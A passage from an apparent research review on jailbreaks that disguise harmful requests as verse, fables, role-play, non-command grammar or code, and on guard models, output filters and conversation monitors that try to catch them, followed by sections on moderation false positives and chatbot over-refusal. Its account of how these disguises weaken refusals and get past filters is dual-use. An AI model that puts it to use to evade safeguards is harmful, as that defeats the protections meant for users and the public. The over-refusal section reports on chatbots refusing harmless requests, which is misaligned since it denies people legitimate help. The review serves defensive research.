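| Skill with figurative language | A larger model, when the request is figurative | A larger model, when the request is plain |

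*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* attributes the poems' effect mainly to mismatched generalisation. It gives competing objectives a larger role in the tales because they came with an analytical task, but says both mechanisms probably operate.

### Removing one poetic device at a time

In May 2026 Icaro Lab published *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, which looks for the cause in a single model, Qwen3-14B. The model's rate of unsafe answers rose from 10.44% for prompts in prose to 46.92% for prompts in verse.

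The researchers tested which parts of the verse mattered by editing 30 pairs of poems and prose requests. They removed one device, such as alliteration, rhyme or metre, from the poem or added it to the prose, then checked whether the answer changed between safe and unsafe. On average, changing one device altered about 16% of the outcomes. For example, removing rhyme turned unsafe answers into refusals for 5 of the 30 poems, and adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 refusals into unsafe answers.

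The researchers concluded that rhyme wasn't the cause in those seven cases. To make the prose rhyme, they had replaced hazardous words with milder synonyms. They then tested vocabulary directly by moving the harmful terms from the prose into the poems. This was the only change that consistently affected safety. Substituting moderately neutral words had no consistent effect. The paper doesn't report how many answers changed when the harmful terms were moved.

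These results support the vocabulary explanation. The researchers also argue, with weaker evidence, that stylistic irregularities add up, so several together weaken a refusal though no single one is necessary. In one example, a poem still got a harmful answer after losing several poetic devices and failed only when almost none were left. But turning a poem back into prose also tends to bring back plain words, so the example can't separate the effect of style from that of vocabulary.

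Thirty pairs are also too few to compare devices. If 5 answers out of 30 change, the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 35%. Some of the 16% may come from rewording alone, since Zhou and colleagues found that even ordinary rewordings change some answers. To check this, the study needed a control in which the researchers reworded each poem but kept all its devices.

The paper's own calibration set gives another reason for caution. In its 20 hand-labelled pairs, the model gave unsafe answers to 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose requests. A sample this small could hide a difference of 30 percentage points, but on its own it gives little reason to think that verse matters.

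### Reading the model's attention

The same study also examined attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier words as it writes each new one. At every step, the model gives each earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights contribute more. Qwen3-14B does this in 40 layers, each with 40 "heads" that assign their own weights. That produces far too many numbers to compare directly, so the researchers reduced them to 72 features per prompt:

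1. They recorded the attention paid to the prompt while the model wrote the first 50 tokens of its answer. For each prompt token, they kept only the largest weight from the 40 heads in each layer.
2. They divided the 50 steps into early, middle and late phases.
3. They sorted the 40 layers into four groups that behaved alike.
4. They labelled the words of the prompt as figurative, harmful, technical, scene-setting, function words (such as "the" and "of") or punctuation, and averaged the attention paid to each kind.

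Three phases, four groups of layers and six kinds of word make 72 combinations. For example, one feature is the average attention from layers 5 and 6 to figurative words early in the answer.

The researchers then trained linear probes on these features. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether some piece of information can be read from a model's internal numbers. It multiplies each feature *f* by a learned weight *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

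P(verse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁f₁ + … + w₇₂f₇₂))

The researchers trained the probe on some of the prompts and tested it on the rest. They kept both versions of each request in the same set, so the probe for verse couldn't benefit from training on the other version of a test request.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Accuracy from always giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|
| Verse or prose | 98.5% | 50% |
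| Safe or unsafe answer, prose only | 67.3% | 50% |
| Safe or unsafe answer, verse only | 65.8% | 53% |

More complex classifiers did no better at predicting safety. The researchers conclude that the model recognises verse well, but that this ability is largely separate from whatever determines its refusals.

But the probe may have been able to recognise verse simply by its length or line breaks. The poems were much longer than the prose, and the "punctuation" label included line breaks. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so each word in a longer prompt tends to receive less attention. The probe relied most on attention to punctuation and function words, and more attention to them made it more likely to predict prose. We would expect this if the probe were partly measuring length. A probe that used only the number of words might do nearly as well, and the researchers could have tested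 one.

The poor predictions of safety are also hard to interpret. A refusal has usually begun well before the 50th token, so by then the network must contain information that distinguishes it from a harmful answer. If the probe still gets a third of the cases wrong, the 72 averages have probably lost that information. The researchers acknowledge that it may be in parts of the network other than attention.

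Researchers disagree about whether attention can explain a model's behaviour. In 2019 Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention does help explain a prediction if one considers only realistic alternative weights. Even if they are right, a probe can detect information in a model but can't show that the model uses it.

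To show that a model uses its internal representation of style when it answers, researchers would have to change that representation and see whether the answer changes. Icaro Lab proposes finding a pattern that corresponds to "poetic processing" and weakening it while the model reads a harmful poem. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) suggests this is feasible. It locates where models encode whether language is metaphorical and changes that encoding to make the models' writing more metaphorical or more literal.

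### Separating words, content and grammar

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tests whether refusals depend only on vocabulary. It sorts 480 plain prose prompts into four equal groups, according to whether the request is harmful and whether it sounds alarming, based on a list of words. Asking how to commit insider trading, for example, is harmful but contains none of the listed words. If refusals depended only on vocabulary, such a request would be no more likely to be refused than a harmless one.

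In a logistic regression, harmful content multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 167 (coefficient 5.12), and alarming language multiplied them by about 9 (coefficient 2.20). Vocabulary therefore matters, but the model in this test was clearly responding to more than that. However, both harmful groups of prompts came from one public collection and the two harmless groups from two others, so the harmful and harmless prompts may also differ in other ways.

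The best evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from changing the grammar of requests. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests written as commands and had a language model rewrite each in seven other grammatical forms, such as questions and statements, which should leave most of the vocabulary in place. They gave every version to 16 models, ten times each, and counted a request as successful if any of the ten answers was harmful. The most successful of the other forms had a success rate between 15 and 71 percentage points higher than commands, depending on the model.

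Allowing ten attempts makes the effect look larger than it would be for an ordinary user. For Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, the increase was 60 points with ten attempts and 24 with one.

Klerings and colleagues then looked for features in that model that respond to commands. When they strengthened one of these, the model refused every harmful request it had previously answered in the other forms. Strengthening randomly chosen features caused refusals only 18% of the time. Weakening the command feature had much less effect, and the model gave harmful answers to only 8 of the 100 commands. The model seems to combine evidence of harm with evidence that the request is a command, so a harmful request in another form may not quite reach the threshold for refusal.

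The researchers also examined three public datasets used for safety and instruction training, and found that they lean heavily towards commands. Training on more varied grammar cut the highest attack success rate from 85% to 8%. This strongly supports mismatched generalisation, because changing what the training covered largely removed the weakness. But Gemma refused 98 of the 100 requests phrased as statements, so an unfamiliar form is not always dangerous. The experiment also didn't test whether training on varied grammar helps with verse.

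### Does the model recognise the harm?

A model may answer a harmful request written as a poem because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but still doesn't refuse. Researchers try to tell which by looking at the model's internal state, the long list of numbers it computes at each token. They average the state over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a "direction", and they can measure how far along it a new request lies.

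*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found one such direction that controls refusal. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons and declining because the model lacks an ability.

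In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued that models represent harm separately from refusal. At the last word of a user's request, the model's internal states for harmful requests were similar whether or not it went on to refuse, but at the last token before the reply, the states grouped by whether it would refuse.

To test whether the harm and refusal directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests asking whether they could cause harm. Pushing the model along the harm direction changed its answer from "no" to "yes". Pushing it along the refusal direction generally didn't change the answer, although the same push makes the model refuse when the request comes without the question.

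Jailbreaks may therefore work in more than one way. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals during three kinds of successful attack, mainly on two small models from Meta and Alibaba:

| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewriting the request's meaning less directly | Suppressed | Present |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

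The persona attack looks like a case of competing objectives, because the model detects the harm but something else prevents a refusal. In the rewriting attack, the model apparently fails to detect the harm, which fits mismatched generalisation or a reliance on vocabulary. Oddly, the model still answered when the refusal signal was present, which suggests that the signal, at least as measured here, doesn't alone determine whether the model refuses.

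Chua and colleagues also found that the harm signal returned as the model wrote the harmful answer, though more weakly for the code attack. This may be because the answer states plainly what the request only implied.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, are more sceptical about the harm signal. They tested 15 models and confirmed that the signal is largely separate from the decision to refuse. But it weakened badly on 2,248 requests reworded to make harmful ones seem safer and harmless ones more alarming. Zhao and colleagues' detector, which reads the signal, ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs, trained on the same examples, scored 75%.

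A more flexible probe scored 81%, about the same as classifiers that used ordinary text embeddings. It beat a comparable embedding classifier on harmful requests that used persuasive arguments, so the internal signal may reflect more than wording. But if the signal mostly reflects wording, it is misleading to say that a model "knows" a disguised request is harmful.

Klerings and colleagues were more optimistic because their harm probe stayed about 70% accurate whatever the grammar. This is compatible with Mishra and colleagues' finding that the signal weakened when they changed the words as well as the grammar. Changing only the grammar keeps most of the words, so a probe that responds to words would also stay about as accurate.

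None of these four studies measured the harm signal in verse. Applying the method to matched poems and prose, with harmless poems as a control, would show whether verse mainly weakens the harm signal, the refusal signal or both.

### Are larger models easier to fool?

A more capable model can have a weakness that a less capable one lacks. When Wei and colleagues sent harmful requests in Base64 in 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies 91% of the time and unsafe ones only 3% of the time, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding. GPT-4, which is more capable, could read it and gave unsafe answers 34% of the time. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

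Bisconti and colleagues suggest that poetry may work the same way. Smaller models may fail to decode the metaphors, or may refuse anything that looks strange. Their results for the 1,200 machine-written poems give this mixed support. The table compares the unsafe rates of a smaller and a larger model from each of six families, with the smaller model first.

| Models | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
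| GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 | 0.8% → 1.1% | 1.5% → 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | 2.3% → 2.0% | 0.6% → 5.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Pro | 8.7% → 10.2% | 64.8% → 66.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 11.5% → 5.1% | 49.6% → 43.4% |
| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Max | 9.7% → 2.9% | 69.1% → 55.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 3.9% → 0.8% | 23.3% → 8.9% |

The larger model did worse on verse in three families and better in the other three. In every family except Claude, the model that was safer in prose was also safer in verse. These differences may therefore depend more on how well each model learned to refuse than on how well it reads poetry. The lab's later test with tales found no substantial effect of model size.

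The unsafe rate can't show whether small models resist the poems or fail to understand them, because it counts both refusals and misunderstandings as safe. One of Bisconti and colleagues' examples of a safe answer says only that the poem describes a complex process metaphorically. A model might write that to avoid helping, or because it hadn't understood the request. Researchers could separate the two by asking each model, in a new conversation, to state in plain words what the poem asks for. If small models usually got this wrong for the poems they had answered safely, their apparent resistance would mostly be a failure to understand.

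## Which defences catch harmful requests in figurative form?

The most promising results come from classifiers trained on many styles of writing and from filters that restate a request plainly before judging it. Most tests use role-play, fictional scenarios and rewording. No one seems to have published a detection rate for a text filter on verse or allegory alone, so any estimate of how well these defences would handle the fable about the fox and the henhouse is partly a guess.

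### Training on varied styles

If a filter misses a style because its training never covered it, the obvious remedy is to add examples of that style. Sharma and colleagues translated, paraphrased and otherwise transformed the training examples for their Constitutional Classifiers, and detection generally improved as they added more kinds of transformation. The 95% refusal rate they reported was on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of the training. That is good evidence that varied training helps with unfamiliar disguises, though the test covered only chemical weapons and the 95% figure combines all the techniques.

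Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) give results for each style in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. Their 1.7-billion-parameter guard model runs in a commercial product from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. From April to June 2026, they retrained it whenever its live traffic revealed a new kind of failure. For each new style, other language models wrote about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. Without the harmless half, the guard could learn to treat the style itself as a sign of harm.

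The original guard had more or less done that with role-play, flagging 97.4% of harmful role-play requests but also 66.9% of harmless ones. After retraining, it flagged 97.7% of the harmful requests and 1.7% of the harmless ones.

The next table shows the guard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on three styles. One of them, classical Chinese, is a literary language that differs greatly from modern Chinese.

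| Training so far | Classical Chinese | Role-play | Mathematical symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Classical Chinese added | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Role-play added | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Mathematical symbols added | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

(Three rounds between the second and third rows added new subjects, such as gambling.)

Training on classical Chinese hardly helped with role-play and didn't help at all with mathematical symbols. The gains carried over better within a style. The guard's score on DeepInception, a published attack that uses fictional scenes and wasn't in the training, rose from 0.82 to 0.98 by the time the guard had learned role-play. A developer who relies on this method therefore has to notice each new style before the guard can learn it.

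Catching up then took 16 to 24 hours a round, including about two hours of staff time. The system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help. It needed more help with the other, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the examples were also weak in that language.

Two of the authors work for Sangfor, the lead author was an intern there, and the main tests come from the company's traffic. The authors have released the test sets, so others can check the scores.

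### Restating a request in plain words

Another approach is to restate the request in plain language before judging it. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* gives some reason to expect this to work, since putting explicit harmful terms back into poems was the only vocabulary change that consistently affected the model's safety. A plain restatement should restore those terms.

*SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) describes a filter that writes five versions of each request that are more direct than the original. These are meant to keep the user's objective and leave out any role-play or scene-setting that merely obscures it. Four language models then rate the original and every rewrite for risk from 0 to 10, and the filter averages their ratings for each version.

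| Average ratings | What the filter does |
|---|---|
| Any version reaches 6 | Blocks the request |
| Every version is below 3 | Passes on the original |
| In between, and the rewrites average higher than the original | Passes on the riskiest rewrite with a warning |
| In between, and they don't | Passes on the original with a warning |

Suppose the fable about the fox scores 2. If one rewrite is a plain request for a way into somebody else's email account and scores 8, the filter blocks the request. But if the rewriting model interprets the fable literally and produces five short summaries about a fox, every version scores low and the filter lets the fable through. The method still depends on a model interpreting the fable correctly, in this case the rewriter.

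Wang and colleagues tested the filter against three published attacks, including DeepInception. It stopped an average of 91.4% of attempts on a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed, and 100% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Llama result is more informative because that model stopped few attempts without the filter, whereas DeepSeek already stopped about 48% to 85%, depending on the attack.

With the filter in place, the two models refused 8% and 12% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, about two percentage points more than without it. Those requests weren't stories, so the figures don't measure how often the filter would block a novelist's requests. The filter also takes a lot of computation, because every request needs five rewrites and 24 risk ratings before the chatbot begins to answer.

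Ordinary paraphrasing doesn't have the same effect. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, audited six defences on six open models, using jailbreak prompts that relied on devices such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. One defence makes seven paraphrases of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. Attacks succeeded 16.0% of the time with it and 13.3% without it. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. A faithful paraphrase of a role-play prompt keeps the role-play, whereas Wang and colleagues tell their rewriter to get to the underlying request.

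A chatbot can also do the restating itself. In *SAID* (2025), the protected model first summarises the user's underlying goal, ignoring any story or role-play. The system then gives the model that summary and searches its reply for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". This avoids training a separate guard. However, the model will summarise the goal wrongly if it misunderstands the story, and the method doesn't help if the model would answer the plain request anyway.

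*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) trains a model to write down the intention behind a request before answering. In one published example, the request was for a defamatory article about a US president, presented as a hypothetical exercise. The trained model identified the purpose and refused, while the untrained model and one using another intention-based defence complied.

### Guard models and written policies

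Most guard models learn a fixed set of harm categories, so changing the rules means retraining them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads a policy the developer supplies with each text and reasons about whether the text breaks that policy. A developer could add a rule that a story counts as harmful if a reader could follow its instructions, and the guard would apply the rule from the next request.

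*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this guard with 17 other open guard models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, which included ten kinds of attack. This guard scored an F1 of 0.87. The best guard, PolyGuard-8B, scored 0.91 without writing out any reasoning. PolyGuard-8B missed 9.6% of the harmful prompts and flagged 9.1% of the harmless ones.

OpenAI's guard missed harmful text considerably more often than it flagged harmless text. In one case it passed crude sexual content because it treated the comic, fictional setting as a sign that the text was harmless. It also wrongly flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice. Better wording in the policy might fix either mistake, but Wu and colleagues didn't test different policies.

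Written reasoning should at least help a developer find such mistakes, though Wu and colleagues found that the explanations from four guards never overlapped by more than 15% with the passages that justified the correct label. The test is harsh because a guard that explains its decision in its own words will share few words with the passage.

Ming and colleagues' tests allow a closer look at figurative and fictional inputs. The scores are again F1.

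| Guard model | Role-play | DeepInception | Classical Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sangfor, after all rounds | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The role-play scores are less impressive than they look. The error rates published for Sangfor's guard imply that about two-thirds of the role-play examples were harmful, so a guard that flagged every example would score about 0.80. Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard score only slightly higher, so they may be wrongly flagging many harmless role-plays, as Sangfor's original guard did. LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma do worse, partly because they were built mainly for English and the traffic mixes Chinese and English.

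A similar problem affects a more recent guard, LR-Guard, which compares competing hypotheses internally to avoid the extra computation of writing out its reasoning. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that it missed 3.3% of the harmful prompts in a jailbreak dataset and flagged 9.05% of the harmless ones. Its precision was 99%, but the dataset had about ten harmful prompts for every harmless one. With equal numbers of each, the same error rates would give a precision of about 91%, and in ordinary traffic, where most prompts are harmless, it would be far lower.

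### Do output filters have an easier job?

The argument for output filters is that someone can disguise a request to get into an email account as a question about a henhouse, but a useful answer will eventually have to mention passwords.

Wu and colleagues' results appear at first to count against this. Sixteen of the 18 guards did better on prompts than on final answers, and the average F1 was 0.76 for prompts and 0.71 for answers. The guards did worse on answers even though they could read the prompt as well.

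But F1 depends on how much of the material is harmful. In this test, 57% of the prompts and 45% of the answers were unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would score 0.73 on prompts and only 0.62 on answers. YuFeng-XGuard-8B scored 0.88 and 0.86. Had 57% of the answers been unsafe too, its published error rates would have given it about 0.89 on answers, and the difference would have disappeared. (WildGuard, which fell from 0.86 to 0.70, probably did find answers harder.)

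The prompts may also have been unusually easy to sort. The harmful ones came from a collection of attacks and the harmless ones from real conversations, so a guard could often separate them by how they were written. A better test of the argument would use disguised requests that a model had answered, and compare how many the same guard caught from the request alone with how many it caught from the answer, at the same false positive rate.

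The argument for output filters depends on the answer being in plain language. When the answer is coded, the exchange classifier from Cunningham and colleagues reads it together with the request, but the classifier then has to work out the code from the request, which output filtering was supposed to make unnecessary.

It also assumes that the harm lies in what a reader could do with the answer. A hateful dog whistle is harmful in itself. If someone asks a chatbot for a cheerful caption to an Agartha video that includes the number 271, the caption will contain no instructions, and the output filter, like the input filter, must recognise what the number means. A platform that checks users' posts has the same problem, because no plainer text follows the post.

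### What a second filter adds

Two imperfect filters can work well together if they make different mistakes. Suppose that an input filter misses 40% of harmful figurative requests, and that an output filter would miss 10% of the answers to them. Out of 1,000 such requests, the input filter lets 400 through. How many of those the output filter also misses depends on how the errors are related:

| Relation between the errors | Missed by both, out of 1,000 |
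|---|---|
| Independent | 40 (4%) |
| Every output miss is also an input miss | 100 (10%) |

In the first case, the output filter misses 10% of the 400, just as it does with any other group. In the second, all 100 of the output filter's misses are among those 400, so the input filter adds no protection. If the two filters never missed the same request, nothing would get through, but nobody should count on that. A developer therefore needs to know the output filter's miss rate on requests that have already got past the input filter, which its average miss rate doesn't show.

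If the chatbot answers the fable with plain advice about passwords, the two filters judge different texts, and their errors may be close to independent. If it answers with more about the fox, both filters have to interpret the same allegory and will probably fail together.

Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each layer on a sample of queries from people they had paid to attack the system, and the attackers' tactics included role-play. With refusal training alone, about 14% of the attacks succeeded. An input filter cut this to 2%, and adding an output filter cut it to 0.5%, so the output filter missed roughly a quarter of the attacks that got past the input filter. Without a figure for the output filter alone, these results can't show whether the two filters' errors were independent.

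Those early classifiers were also unusable because they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved pair that guarded against chemical weapons refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model alone, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

False positives can accumulate as well. If each of two filters wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and either one can block, together they may block nearly 2%. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by averaging the scores of a text classifier and a probe of the protected model's activations, then applying one threshold to the average. The probe's scores correlated less with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and the combination stopped more attacks than either part alone.

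Their final system runs the probe on all traffic, which adds almost no compute, and calls the text classifier only for the roughly 5.5% that the probe flags as suspicious. The table compares this system with their earlier designs, with compute shown relative to the first row.

| Design | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
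| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell, but the improvement in the last row's security is less certain. It rests on a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 queries, and the true rate could be as high as the first row's. All four designs guard only against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that wanted the same protection against fraud or hacking would have to redraw the line between harmful and harmless requests, which may be much less clear in those areas.

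The results also don't separate metaphor from other disguises. Mishra and colleagues found that the harm signal inside a model weakens when someone rewords a request to sound safer, so a probe might have the same trouble with a well-made fable as a text filter does. Cunningham and colleagues' probe was trained on far more targeted examples, which may make it better at catching such requests.

### Whole conversations and accounts

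A filter that reads one message at a time can't detect a harmful purpose that only emerges over several. The audit by Pratap and colleagues included a monitor that checks a conversation after every turn. For each turn, the monitor estimates how much more the message resembles a harmful conversation than a harmless one, and adds this evidence, *ℓ*, to a running total, *G*:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

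This defence stops the conversation once the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 5 and four turns contribute −1, 1, 1 and 2, the total goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 4, so the conversation continues. The method works well when harmful turns reliably add evidence, but not when each turn looks ordinary.

In 6,000 conversations that spread a harmful goal over four turns, 42.1% of the attacks succeeded, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of the successful ones, or about 306 of roughly 2,500. Even the four models that had refused all 100 single-message attacks complied in some of the conversations.

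This is a poor result for one kind of monitor, and it may not apply to others. The published design doesn't specify how to combine the evidence, so the auditors chose their own rule. A language model that assessed the whole transcript at once might do better. The labels are also a weakness, because LlamaGuard-3-8B was used to label which attacks had succeeded, and people checked only a subset. In Wu and colleagues' tests, that model scored only 0.66 on answers and tended to miss harmful ones.

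Reviewing a whole account gives a filter many more chances to catch someone. Suppose it flags only 5% of a person's disguised attempts and 0.05% of ordinary messages. Forty attempts would produce two flags on average, and at least one flag 87% of the time if each attempt were independent. An innocent user would average one flag per 2,000 messages. A reviewer could ignore a single flag from a heavy user and look closely at an account with two flags in forty messages.

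Repeated attempts are rarely independent, though. A filter that misses one version of the fable will probably miss a similar one, so the real chance of catching the user could be well below 87%. No company seems to have published how many harmful accounts its review catches or how many innocent ones it flags. Account review also comes too late if the first answer gave the user what they needed.

### Glossaries and people who know the communities

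Restating a hateful dog whistle in plain language helps only if the rewriter already knows its coded meaning, so a filter needs information from outside the text. A glossary supplies definitions that the software can add to a language model's prompt.

The evidence for this comes from the recognition tests by Kruk, de Kock and their colleagues, in which models did fairly well when the prompt included definitions or example posts. There seems to be no published comparison of a live filter with and without a glossary, so the effect on what gets blocked is unknown.

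In *Cracking the Code*, Wei and colleagues discuss an earlier attempt to detect implicit hate with background information from Wikipedia, which helped only a little because many abbreviations and borrowed words have no entry. People who read the forums where these terms appear, study them or are targets of the abuse can supply the missing definitions. They can also say when a term has changed its meaning or when its targets have begun using it themselves, which a list of definitions alone won't show.

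Ming and colleagues' system suggests how a company might organise this work. Staff collect at least 30 examples of a new threat from customers, research papers and security forums, and a person confirms every threat before retraining begins. Ming and colleagues keep this human check partly because it makes the training data hard for outsiders to poison. A glossary that accepts public suggestions would need a similar check, or people could submit an opponent's ordinary vocabulary as hate speech.

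Keeping defences up to date matters more for emoji and arbitrary code words than for political phrases such as "inner city", which have kept their coded uses for decades. Users can replace an emoji or a code word as soon as moderators learn it.

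## Who is wrongly blocked when filters look for hidden meanings?

Filters that look for hidden meanings also block people whose harmless words resemble a code, an insult or a dangerous request. The best-documented cases involve speakers of African American English and LGBTQ+ people who use reclaimed slurs. There is much less evidence about poets and novelists.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 0.1% of a million messages are harmful. A filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right. If *p* is the share of messages that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

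rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

A rarer code makes this worse, because the filter has less to find but makes almost as many mistakes.

| Harmful messages | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

A moderator can improve these odds by checking only messages that contain a known coded term. In Kruk and colleagues' search for such terms, GPT-4 labelled about one match in six as coded. At that share, about 95% of the same filter's flags would be right. But literal uses of a coded term are among the hardest harmless messages to recognise, so the false positive rate would probably rise. If it reached 20%, fewer than half of the flags would be right, and every wrong flag would affect someone who had used the term innocently.

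An average false positive rate can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose one group writes 10% of the harmless messages and the filter flags them at twice the rate of everyone else's. If the overall rate is still 1%, the group's rate is 1.8%, and its members receive 18% of the wrongful flags.

### Dialect and reclaimed words

In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English correlated with "toxic" labels in widely used hate speech datasets. Models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets. Annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found a similar bias in all of them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin,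 Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews this work.

Those classifiers are old, but newer models still treat the dialect differently. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. The models were about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on texts in African American English than in mainstream English, and they often scored the mainstream version higher. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) asked ten language models about speakers of different dialects. Nine associated speakers of African American English with more negative adjectives when the speaker was a neighbour, and all ten did when the speaker was a roommate. Neither paper counted blocked posts, so it is unclear whether current filters still flag the dialect at twice the normal rate.

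Reclaimed slurs are insults that the targeted group now uses among its own members, often with pride or affection. In 2021, Röttger and colleagues tested four classifiers with the HateCheck test suite. The classifiers correctly allowed only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but almost all harmless sentences with ordinary swearing. Their training data presumably included plenty of harmless swearing but few reclaimed slurs. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes found that a popular toxicity scorer rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The drag queens were trading mock insults, which the researchers describe as a way of coping with hostility.

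Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. WildGuard, a guard model designed for chatbot conversations rather than social media posts, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one. Across all the models, agreement with the majority view of community members ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest on the n-word, and Chance and Chang conclude that the models serve Black users worst.

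That conclusion is less secure than it looks. The labels come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), for which 21 people from the affected communities judged the posts. Their agreement on whether a use was reclaimed was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.10 for the one against gay people and −0.03 for the n-word. A model can hardly match a majority view that is close to random, and the models did best on the slur where annotators agreed most and worst on the one where they agreed least.

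Another result in the same study is more convincing. Annotators said whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author were an outsider. In effect, Perspective scored posts with the n-word as though outsiders had written them all. Its scores differed by an average of 0.14 from the share of annotators who would report the post if an outsider wrote it, but by 0.42 from the share who would report it if a member did.

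### Sexual health and suicide prevention

Complaints about blocked health information are common, but no one seems to have published false positive rates for such posts. Some of the TikTok creators interviewed in 2022 had lost educational posts. In the Polish article *Algospeak, czyli jak uniknąć bana w social mediach*, Kasprzak (2026) reports that the abortion centre AboTak, satirical accounts and some sex education posts have lost reach on Facebook. To calculate a rate from such reports, researchers would need to know how many similar posts Facebook did not restrict.

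Chatbots are easier to test, because anyone can send them harmless questions and count the refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for five recent models in seven languages. No model refused more than 0.15% of harmless questions about suicide and self-harm when tested without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, the highest rate was 0.45%. Across all 16 subjects tested, the highest rates were 0.59% without a system prompt and 1.54% with the app's prompt.

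Those instructions raised Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests from 94.7% to 99.5%. They also raised its rate of refusing harmless requests from 0% to 0.34%.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal happens when a chatbot refuses a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. It warns that training a model to refuse harmful requests more often can also make it refuse harmless ones like this more often. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), researchers first measured the problem with XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts, and later with OR-Bench, which has 80,000. The XSTest researchers mainly blamed "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to an alarming word regardless of what the sentence means.

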